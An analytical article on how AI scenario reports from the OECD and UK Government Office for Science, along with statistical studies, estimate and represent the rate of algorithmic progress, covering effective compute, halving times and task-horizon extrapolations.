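# How AI scenarios model the rate of algorithmic progress

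## Algorithmic progress and its place in a scenario

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better methods and data rather than from more computation. It lets developers match earlier performance with less computation or get more performance from the computation they already have. Examples include new network architectures and better ways of filtering training text. The research institute Epoch AI, on its page *AI software progress*, includes data quality and training techniques in the term, but some studies leave one or the other out.

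People who write scenarios of AI's future have to assume a rate of algorithmic progress. The supply of chips is growing, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. It is harder to decide how much further improvement to credit to better methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, collects estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Over five years the low figure compounds to a factor of about 240 and the high one to nearly 800 million. Some of that spread is due to uncertainty, and some arises because people measure different things under the same name.

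### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. For language models the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, switch on only part of the network for each token. For those, N covers only the active parameters, the convention in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

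Two models from 2024 are an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July, had a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, between eleven and twelve times less than for Llama. The gap in processor time was similar, with 2.8 million hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million for Llama, according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless did better on key benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*.

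Compute efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rose about elevenfold between these two models. The pair illustrates the term but gives a poor estimate of the rate of progress, since an elevenfold saving in five months would compound to more than 300-fold in a year. Meta had kept to a standard architecture and, by its own account, got its gains mainly from better data and larger scale. A competitor with a more economical design could therefore have achieved part of the saving on the day Llama 3.1 came out.

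Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is set to 1 at some reference date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines effective compute as the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the newer methods. Measured against Llama's methods, DeepSeek-V3 has an effective compute of at least 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although DeepSeek used less than a tenth of that to train it. The figure is meaningful only for a given reference model and measure of performance.

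Because the identity is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(efficiency) + log(training compute)

Growth rates therefore add when stated in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that over about ten years better methods contributed more than four orders of magnitude and larger training runs seven, for a total of eleven or more. If training compute grows 5-fold in a future year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. If a chip shortage cuts compute growth to 2-fold and efficiency still grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 6-fold. The share owed to methods then rises from about 40% to about 60%, so the forecast depends more on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

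### From halving times to yearly factors

Many studies report a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings per year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5× | 0.16 | about 7× |
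| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | about 180× |
| 3 months | 16× | 1.2 | about 1 million× |
| 2 months | 64× | 1.8 | about 1 billion× |

The 8-month row matches the best-known statistical estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Other writers often round this estimate to 3× a year. When halving times are short, the effect of a small change is easy to underestimate. Shortening the halving time from three months to two quadruples the yearly factor, while shortening it from 22 months to 21 changes the factor very little.

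Similar estimates can also seem to agree when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure concerns training compute. The 7½-month figure concerns the cost of running models, and comes from a study that divided out the falling price of hardware to isolate efficiency.

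### What the rate measures

Better methods shift the curve that relates compute to performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences. The access effect is that the same performance costs less, so more organisations can afford it (a leftward shift of the curve). The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model (an upward shift). They use "compute efficiency" in a wider sense, performance per dollar, which includes cheaper chips. The two effects can proceed at very different rates, because the performance gained depends on how steeply performance rises with compute, and near a ceiling it hardly rises. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later methods could make them cheaper but not noticeably better.

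Even when performance is held fixed, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the level chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) cites a study of image recognition in which the estimated time for the required compute to halve varies by up to an order of magnitude with the target accuracy. Ho also notes that the estimate can depend on whether one asks how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. The two factors are equal if new methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every performance level. If newer methods also gain more from each extra unit of compute, the savings grow with performance, so the first factor is larger than the second.

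Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given compute budget. Scher (2025) notes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that analysts can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing the results of experiments nobody ran, such as what a developer in 2012 would have achieved with 2012 methods and a vastly larger compute budget. To estimate this, researchers usually train a family of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

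Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the follower knows the result is possible, can often find out roughly how it was achieved, and can train on the leader's outputs, a practice loosely known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, cites earlier work on an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Such savings usually exclude the compute used to train the larger model, which has to exist first. In a later essay, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay level by copying and distilling. He thinks those methods narrow the gap severalfold but probably do not close it.

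Scher raises the counterargument that a better algorithm is worth most at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, but he is unsure how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks. His range of 16× to 60× a year still describes only catch-up, so a scenario writer who applies it to the next model from a leading laboratory is misapplying it.

The 8-month estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and receives a reward for success. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement since that estimate has come from post-training. They give GPT-5 as an example of greater efficiency, because it probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat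 it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's choice to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

There is no reason to expect the same rate of progress in both stages. A single post-training technique can produce a large jump. Epoch AI's essay lists estimates of 5× to 30× for individual techniques, and about 10× for early reasoning models on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a reliable trend. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, so a model that took little compute to train may need a lot to run, and a comparison of training compute alone will miss this.

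### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, usually without a probability. A forecast attaches a probability or a range to something that people can later check. For example, a commenter on Scher's post took a DeepSeek model of September 2025, with an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and predicted that within a year some developer would match its benchmark score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% range of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The central figure implies a roughly 13-fold reduction in training compute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by contrast, describes four scenarios for 2030 and treats all of them as plausible.

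Forecasters and scenario writers use evidence differently. A forecaster must weigh every rate of algorithmic progress that might occur. Scenario writers look for critical uncertainties, factors that are both important and hard to predict, and vary them between stories. Algorithmic progress is clearly one of these. Each story needs a defensible rate, and that rate must fit the rest of the story even though no probability is assigned to it. For example, if investment collapses and laboratories close but efficiency still triples every year, the writers must explain who is doing the research.

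### Four ways to represent the driver

A scenario writer can describe algorithmic progress with a qualitative label, a constant rate, a rate that depends on compute or research effort, or a rate that AI's own research increases.

The OECD describes algorithmic progress with labels that range from no major breakthroughs to significant ones. Labels are easy to read and don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. But two readers may both accept the phrase "some algorithmic innovations" while one assumes progress of 1.5× a year and the other 2.8×, and after five years their estimates would differ by a factor of more than twenty.

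If algorithmic progress has a constant rate, efficiency after t years is F^t times its starting level, where F is the yearly factor. Ho and colleagues assume this in their statistical model, where efficiency depends only on the date. The model therefore treats every laboratory as equally advanced at any given time, which Ho has since called clearly false. Some modellers add a limit. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, efficiency starts growing at a baseline rate, and growth slows to zero as the total gain approaches an assumed maximum, whose default range comes from an internal poll. A constant rate is transparent and easy to vary, but it doesn't respond to what happens to chips and researchers in the scenario.

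A rate that depends on compute or research effort removes that defect. The rate depends on compute partly because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a handful of these innovations account for most past gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that, if they are right, measured progress would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. In that case, the two terms in the logarithmic sum are no longer independent, and a scenario with fewer chips has less effective compute because both its training runs and its efficiency gains are smaller.

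The parameter r measures the returns to research effort as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r = 1, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency; if r = 2, it quadruples efficiency. In this model, steady exponential progress requires research input to keep doubling at a steady pace. Experiments need chips as well as people, so a shortage of compute can slow progress by limiting research, even if no innovation is scale-dependent.

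In the remaining option, AI systems do part of the research. Better algorithms make these systems more capable or more numerous, and the systems then find further algorithms. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves to superintelligence within a few years, works this way. In the simplest models, which hold hardware fixed and have AI do all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies a crucial question that these simple models can miss, which is whether the important improvements carry over from small AI models to large ones. If researchers can recognise a good idea only by testing it at large scale, automated researchers will have to wait for chips, as human researchers do.

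## How government and institutional foresight reports treat algorithmic progress

Governments and international organisations that publish AI scenarios mostly describe algorithmic progress in words. The most detailed example is the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) that uses evidence up to October 2025. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has also published two sets of scenarios for 2030. It developed the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 and later updated it in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). All three publications treat better algorithms as one of several causes of a general change in AI's capabilities. Most of their numbers are about those capabilities, and the few about algorithms need checking.

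### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and asked an OECD expert group to comment on the scenarios. They also used standard foresight techniques such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. They extrapolated past trends mainly to make the scenarios concrete and consistent.

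The four scenarios were not assigned probabilities because the uncertainty was judged too great. However, when the nine experts interviewed were asked what performance they expected in 2030, they described levels that fit the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Nine people are too few to support a percentage, but someone who reads only the four summaries will miss this clustering, because the summaries make the scenarios look equally likely. The interviewers also asked about capabilities, human involvement and timing, but none of their listed questions was about how fast methods would improve.

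In 2023, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties for its AI scenarios: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. GO-Science discarded the internally inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the published set, GO-Science gives two scenarios the highest capability score of 5 and only one, "AI Disappoints", the lowest score of 1. Scenarios chosen for diversity are good test cases for a policy, but the number of fast scenarios in the set does not indicate how likely fast progress is.

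In its 2026 update, GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty and moved the constraints on AI development into the capability category. Algorithmic efficiency is now one of eight topics under capability, along with compute, data and the automation of AI research. GO-Science does not vary algorithmic efficiency in either set of scenarios while holding the other topics fixed.

### What the stories assume about new methods

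The OECD scenarios differ in what researchers discover after 2025 as well as in how much computation they have.

| OECD scenario | AI systems in 2030 | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025 | No innovation comparable to the transformer or to reasoning models |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days | The easy discoveries have run out and improvement is gradual |
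| Progress Continues | Able to do many digital tasks that take a person about a month | Innovations as important as those of the past decade, or continued gains from scale |
| Progress Accelerates | Equal or superior to people at most or all cognitive tasks | Breakthroughs, together with larger training runs and growing help from AI itself |

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. The "or" in the third row means that Progress Continues does not require sustained algorithmic progress if larger models keep bringing gains. Hobbs and colleagues add that changes in investment, public attitudes or policy could also bring about any of the four scenarios. Each scenario's name therefore describes a result with several possible causes.

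In eight variants, progress is uneven across abilities. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", developers use reinforcement learning to improve coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to other work. In "Forgetful AI", they make breakthroughs in creativity and vision while memory and learning lag. Describing the driver in words has the advantage of capturing both cases, which a single efficiency factor cannot do because it measures how fast methods improve but not which abilities they improve.

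Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each scenario. As evidence for a stall, they cite earlier "winters", periods when AI research stopped producing major advances, and signs that larger models were already improving less than developers had hoped. Against this, they argue that past trends make some useful innovations likely, and that even disappointing returns to scale would bring some improvement.

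The argument for a slowdown is that current approaches may be maturing with nothing to replace them. Training for reasoning may also produce brittle skills, and each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models has needed about 100 times the compute of the one before. As evidence for continued progress, Hobbs and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. They also suggest it may be reasonable to expect further innovations on the level of the transformer within five years.

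That expectation deserves some caution. The paper's two main examples of transformative innovation are the transformer, from 2017, and reasoning models, from 2024. If two such events in the thirteen years from 2012 to 2025 reflect a constant random rate, the chance of at least one more in five years is 1 − e^(−10/13), or about 54%. This is only a rough check, because the count depends heavily on what counts as transformative. Still, it shows that the evidence supports a steady average rate of efficiency improvement better than it supports a prediction that another landmark will arrive on time.

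The main algorithmic argument for continued progress is that reasoning, tool use and memory are receiving more attention and could improve quickly even if learning from massive datasets has matured. However, Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold a year and would reach the limit set by total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, around 2026. Part of the recent improvement in reasoning therefore came from quickly scaling up a new method, and developers cannot repeat that step unless they find another method that uses little compute at first.

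Algorithmic progress could accelerate if AI systems propose algorithms or speed up experiments. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI has already found improvements to algorithms used in AI development. But they also note that current systems have limited originality, that compute for experiments is scarce, and that new ideas may become harder to find.

GO-Science groups its five 2026 scenarios into three capability trajectories. On the slowest ("Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"), scarce compute, weaknesses in current architectures and poor data hold AI back. On the middle trajectory ("Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy"), rapid progress continues because of larger models, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. On the fastest ("Take-Off"), AI systems automate AI research and improve their successors in a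 rapid cycle.

The two slow scenarios have different implications for algorithmic progress. In Slow Burn, developers probably need new architectures and keep looking for them, so a sudden breakthrough could come in the 2030s. In Open Frontier, progress slows because a conflict cuts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and the gap between these and the best proprietary systems narrows. Catch-up progress therefore remains strong while frontier progress slows.

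GO-Science also makes an assumption about catch-up in its figures for the gap. It cites an estimate that open-weight models currently trail equivalent closed ones by about three months, and sets the lag at around 18 months in Transformation Economy. It does not convert either lag into a rate at which compute requirements fall. That would also require an estimate of how fast the frontier is advancing, because an 18-month lag is a larger gap in capability when the frontier advances faster.

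### The evidence on efficiency

The OECD paper sets out its evidence on algorithms in Annex C, starting with the eight-month halving time. Hobbs and colleagues report that, by the same measure, better algorithms account for roughly 5–40% of performance gains, and more compute, data and parameters account for the rest. The transformer alone accounted for more than 10% of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023. They take this to mean that one innovation can matter a great deal, but that overall progress has come from many.

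In the annex, Hobbs and colleagues offer two further measurements as signs of rapid algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a fixed score in image classification fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a halving time of about 15 months. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold from 2022 to 2024, a halving time of about three months. The second rate is five times as fast as the first, but the tasks differ, and the price of running a model also falls when hardware gets cheaper.

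The annex's list of major advances has a similar problem. It includes training on human feedback and instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. OpenAI found that these methods could make people prefer a model to a predecessor 100 times larger. The eight-month figure covers only pre-training, so it would reflect almost none of such an improvement. The list therefore supports the view that algorithmic progress is broad, but not the eight-month figure printed beside it.

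Hobbs and colleagues leave open whether algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. They cite Josephson's argument that the most important recent innovations bring little benefit in small systems, and an analysis by Barnett that finds compute limits unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Josephson tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth of the full model. A test of that size can show that a method brings little benefit in a small model, but it can't show that the method brings a large benefit at the frontier. Whether progress depends on growing compute matters for scenarios with a chip shortage, such as Open Frontier.

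The UK update of 2026 has a much shorter entry on algorithmic efficiency, and its one figure for training efficiency appears to be wrong. GO-Science writes that, on one estimate, reasoning methods have raised the training efficiency of frontier models "by almost 90%". The paper it cites, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025), found that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training compute to match the reasoning model o1 on three benchmarks.

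A tenfold gain in efficiency is a 900% rise, and it reduces the compute developers need for the same result by 90%. A 90% rise in efficiency is a factor of only 1.9, which reduces the compute needed by 47%. GO-Science most likely confused the saving in compute with the gain in efficiency, and its wording understates the estimate about fivefold. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a factor of ten corresponds to 27 months of ordinary progress and a factor of 1.9 to about seven, so a policymaker who relies on the sentence would mistake a very large jump for less than a year's normal improvement.

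GO-Science is most explicit about its scenarios with higher adoption and labour displacement, where it assumes that the historical trend of exponential gains in pre-training compute efficiency continues, along with exponential growth in the computing power of the world's AI chips. This implies a constant rate of progress, but GO-Science does not give the rate or say what happens to efficiency in the low-adoption scenarios.

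The assumption is thinly sourced. One of its three references, an Epoch AI page labelled 2026f, is missing from the reference list. The other two are a paper on algorithmic efficiency and the falling cost of running models, and a study of competition in generative AI markets. Neither appears, from its title, to measure pre-training efficiency. GO-Science also says that post-training has recently brought the largest improvements, so even a well-documented pre-training trend would cover only part of what drives its faster scenarios. It does call these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling of the technical limits.

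### From one doubling time to four branches

In Annex D, Hobbs and colleagues put numbers on the OECD's four labels using the task horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Their data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI models. For software engineering, they start with a horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months, and they vary only the doubling time. Their results for mid-2030 are consistent with a span of about 56 months, or eight doublings if the doubling time stays at seven months.

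In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last: 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8. The first n doublings together take

t = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

horizon = 137 × (1 + 0.3t/7)^2.64 minutes

The exponent 2.64 is ln 2 / ln 1.3. Because this exponent is fixed, the horizon grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, as it would with a constant doubling time. The doubling time lengthens by 0.3 months each month and reaches about two years by mid-2030.

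In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The intervals 7, 6.3, 5.67 and so on form a geometric series whose sum is 7/0.1 = 70 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months:

horizon = 137 × (1 − t/70)^(−6.58) minutes

The formula reaches infinity at t = 70, in the second half of 2031.

| Scenario | Assumption | Calculated horizon after 56 months | Published figure for mid-2030 |
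|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every 7 months | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | about 90,000 hours | over 1 month |

The published figures use 24-hour days, so the tasks seem shorter than they are. A person working eight hours a day would need about 73 working days, or more than three months, for a 585-hour task. The "one month" cut-off is a calendar month of 730 hours, which is over four months of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating there because they doubt that the task horizon remains a useful measure beyond that point. The accelerating branch reaches the cut-off after about 41 months, early in 2029, so their chart doesn't show it rising to infinity.

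The annex calls the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and gives dates for other values. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the capabilities of Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027. At 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration by 2037. The date therefore varies by ten years depending on a parameter that nobody has measured. Even a good estimate of that parameter would not isolate algorithmic progress, because it would describe the speed of capability growth as a whole. The annex has no separate variable for algorithmic efficiency, and larger training runs, better data, better methods and more computation per answer could all lengthen the horizon.

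### Whether a stall is still plausible

GO-Science cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of 12 hours on software tasks by February 2026. That is more than twice the level at which the Progress Stalls branch would remain in 2030. It is also earlier than in the other branches, which all reach 12 hours in 2027, after 16 to 20 months.

The comparison is inexact because METR revised its test tasks in January 2026 and success on tasks this long is hard to measure. The OECD annex also gives two figures for the starting point, GPT-5's horizon: 217 minutes in the text and 137 in the table, possibly because someone wrote 2 hours 17 minutes as 217. Doubling the larger figure would still put the plateau at only 7.2 hours.

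A stall could still begin later, because its possible causes, such as the limits of current methods or a collapse in investment, do not depend on the horizon being four hours. Hobbs and colleagues mention a path on which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then levels off. Their rule of one further doubling, applied to February 2026, would place the plateau at about 24 hours. Reusing the scenario would require updating the plateau level and stating when the stall starts.

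The same measurements cast doubt on the seven-month doubling time that GO-Science repeats in its annex. The figures in its introduction, about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling roughly every three months. At seven months per doubling, 4 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by February 2026. The change of test tasks may explain some of the difference, but the newer figures do not support calling seven months "the current trend".

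None of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios includes a stall. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than today's, and in both slow scenarios the slowdown begins only after 2028. GO-Science lists continued improvement as a key finding, partly because companies could still find better ways to build existing models into products. This range is narrower than the OECD's, which includes a plateau near the 2025 level. The OECD had concluded four months earlier that the evidence could not rule one out. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also has a scenario named "Plateau" among its futures for advanced AI.

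Ruling out a halt is reasonable if the claim is about products and services in 2030, since companies had not finished putting the models of 2026 to use. It is harder to justify for algorithmic progress, because products can keep improving for years after the compute needed to train a model stops falling. A scenario in which AI "continues to improve" may therefore include no new algorithms.

Agreement among these institutions is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people advised them. The OECD notes that its paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Members of that report's writing team had commented on a draft of the OECD paper, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts interviewed for it. GO-Science lists Hobbs among the experts it consulted and the OECD paper among its references. The Safety Report adds more detail on the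 drivers of progress, but its support for a wide range of futures is not an independent assessment of how likely those futures are.

### What the labels conceal

A label such as "slows" restricts algorithmic progress only loosely, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, as in the earlier example, and that these rates together produce the OECD's seven-month doubling of the task horizon. Suppose also that every doubling requires the same multiplication of effective compute. Effective compute then grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, of which training compute supplies 0.70, or 59%.

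If algorithmic progress stopped completely while compute kept growing 5-fold, the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to nearly 12 (7/0.59). After 56 months the horizon would be about 62 hours, close to the 58 hours in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario. A total halt in algorithmic progress would therefore look like a slowdown by 2030, and a reader of the scenario could not distinguish it from somewhat slower growth in both compute and efficiency.

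The calculation is crude because it ignores the computation that models use on each answer and assumes that efficiency and compute affect the horizon in the same way. But it shows that the same label can cover situations that call for different policies. If methods have stopped improving and only larger training runs push AI forward, governments can influence its speed through chips and electricity. Much of the progress would continue despite chip controls if compute is scarce and better methods provide most of the improvement, unless the methods themselves depend on compute.

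Scenario writers have good reasons to describe much of algorithmic progress in words rather than numbers. An uninvented architecture has no measured growth rate, and neither does a loss of investor confidence. A story can also connect such events in an order that policymakers can follow. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, for example, a market correction leads developers to shift from pure software research towards building products. Scenario writers could keep these advantages while also giving each scenario a yearly efficiency factor and saying whether it covers post-training.

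Assumptions about algorithms can pass unnoticed into later work. In a case study presented by GO-Science, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios for its own planning. The department assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Algorithmic efficiencies help drive AI progress in all three, so the exercise does not test the department's plans against a future in which those efficiencies run out.

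## Statistical studies of published models

The eight-month halving time in the OECD paper comes from a study of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Researchers developed its method by first retraining image classifiers to reach an old score, then fitting an equation to published results for many classifiers, and finally adapting the equation to language models. The OECD's 2026 annex cites the studies behind the first and last steps, so its evidence on training efficiency ends in 2023.

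### Retraining to a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained the later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach this target.

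By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Each pass through the training images took half as many operations, and the network needed 22 times fewer passes. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

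The result depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell when training the newer networks, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, equivalent to one or two of the five and a half halvings they found.

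### From one target to a fitted equation

The choice of target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell, this time counting only the model's first guess. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84% and every three weeks for 88%. Most of the variation comes from the 88% target, which was close to the best results of the time. An early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from better methods.

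Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used the whole record instead of one target. They fitted this equation to more than 120 published ImageNet classifiers:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Each year of better methods raises C by α_year, and each doubling of compute raises it by α_compute × ln 2. The halving time is the period over which better methods raise C as much as a doubling of compute would:

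halving time = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 9 months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. Over five years, that interval implies an efficiency gain of anywhere from 5-fold to more than 100,000-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap between their estimate of 9 months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to AlexNet being an easy target. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for a target slightly below AlexNet's accuracy is 7.7 months. The two studies also used different data. Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks, while Erdil and Besiroglu used the originally published results and excluded re-implementations as unreliable.

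The equation has a constant rate of progress because there were too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. Erdil and Besiroglu warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant, so a scenario writer who extends their trend is extending an average rate of progress.

### The language-model equation

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had enough information to use 231 of the models. The models were tested on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The measure on all three is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, L.

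They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A and B set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited data, and the exponents α and β determine how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow.

To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

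N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are yearly growth rates. A model published later thus performs like an earlier one with more parameters and more data. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = a × α and β_year = b × β. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and

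halving time = ln 2 / (a + b) years

In the preprint, the fitted values for parameters are α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, so a is about 0.06. For data, β is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, so b is 0.90. Their sum, 0.96, means that efficiency multiplies by 2.6 each year and the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

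On these figures, nearly all the progress comes from better use of data. But neither yearly term is statistically distinguishable from zero. When one is high in a resample, the other is low, so the data determine their combined effect much more precisely than the split between them. Ho and colleagues also cannot tell whether the later models used their data better or simply had better data. This study therefore cannot supply the data efficiency assumptions for a scenario in which good training text is scarce.

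They chose the equation by comparing 15 versions, each with six settings of a penalty that discourages large coefficients. For each of the 90 combinations, they left out one language model, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the missing result, and repeated this for every model in the data. Their preferred version gives each of the three tests its own A and B but uses the same rate of progress for all of them. It sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. This version explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted results. Versions with no algorithmic progress had prediction errors at least about 30% larger. This is good evidence that later models did better for their size and data, but it does not show that they improved at a steady rate.

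### Two intervals for the same headline

Ho and colleagues give a halving time of about eight months in both the preprint and the version presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The preprint reports a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the conference abstract reports a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

The preprint's interval covers only the preferred equation. The conference version's wider interval pools estimates from many versions of the equation, with a median of 7.5 months, so it reflects disagreement about the right equation as well as noise in the data. Its probability is unclear because the abstract calls it a 90% interval and the main text calls it a 95% interval. For the preferred equation alone, Ho and colleagues obtained 6.1 months in the conference version, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

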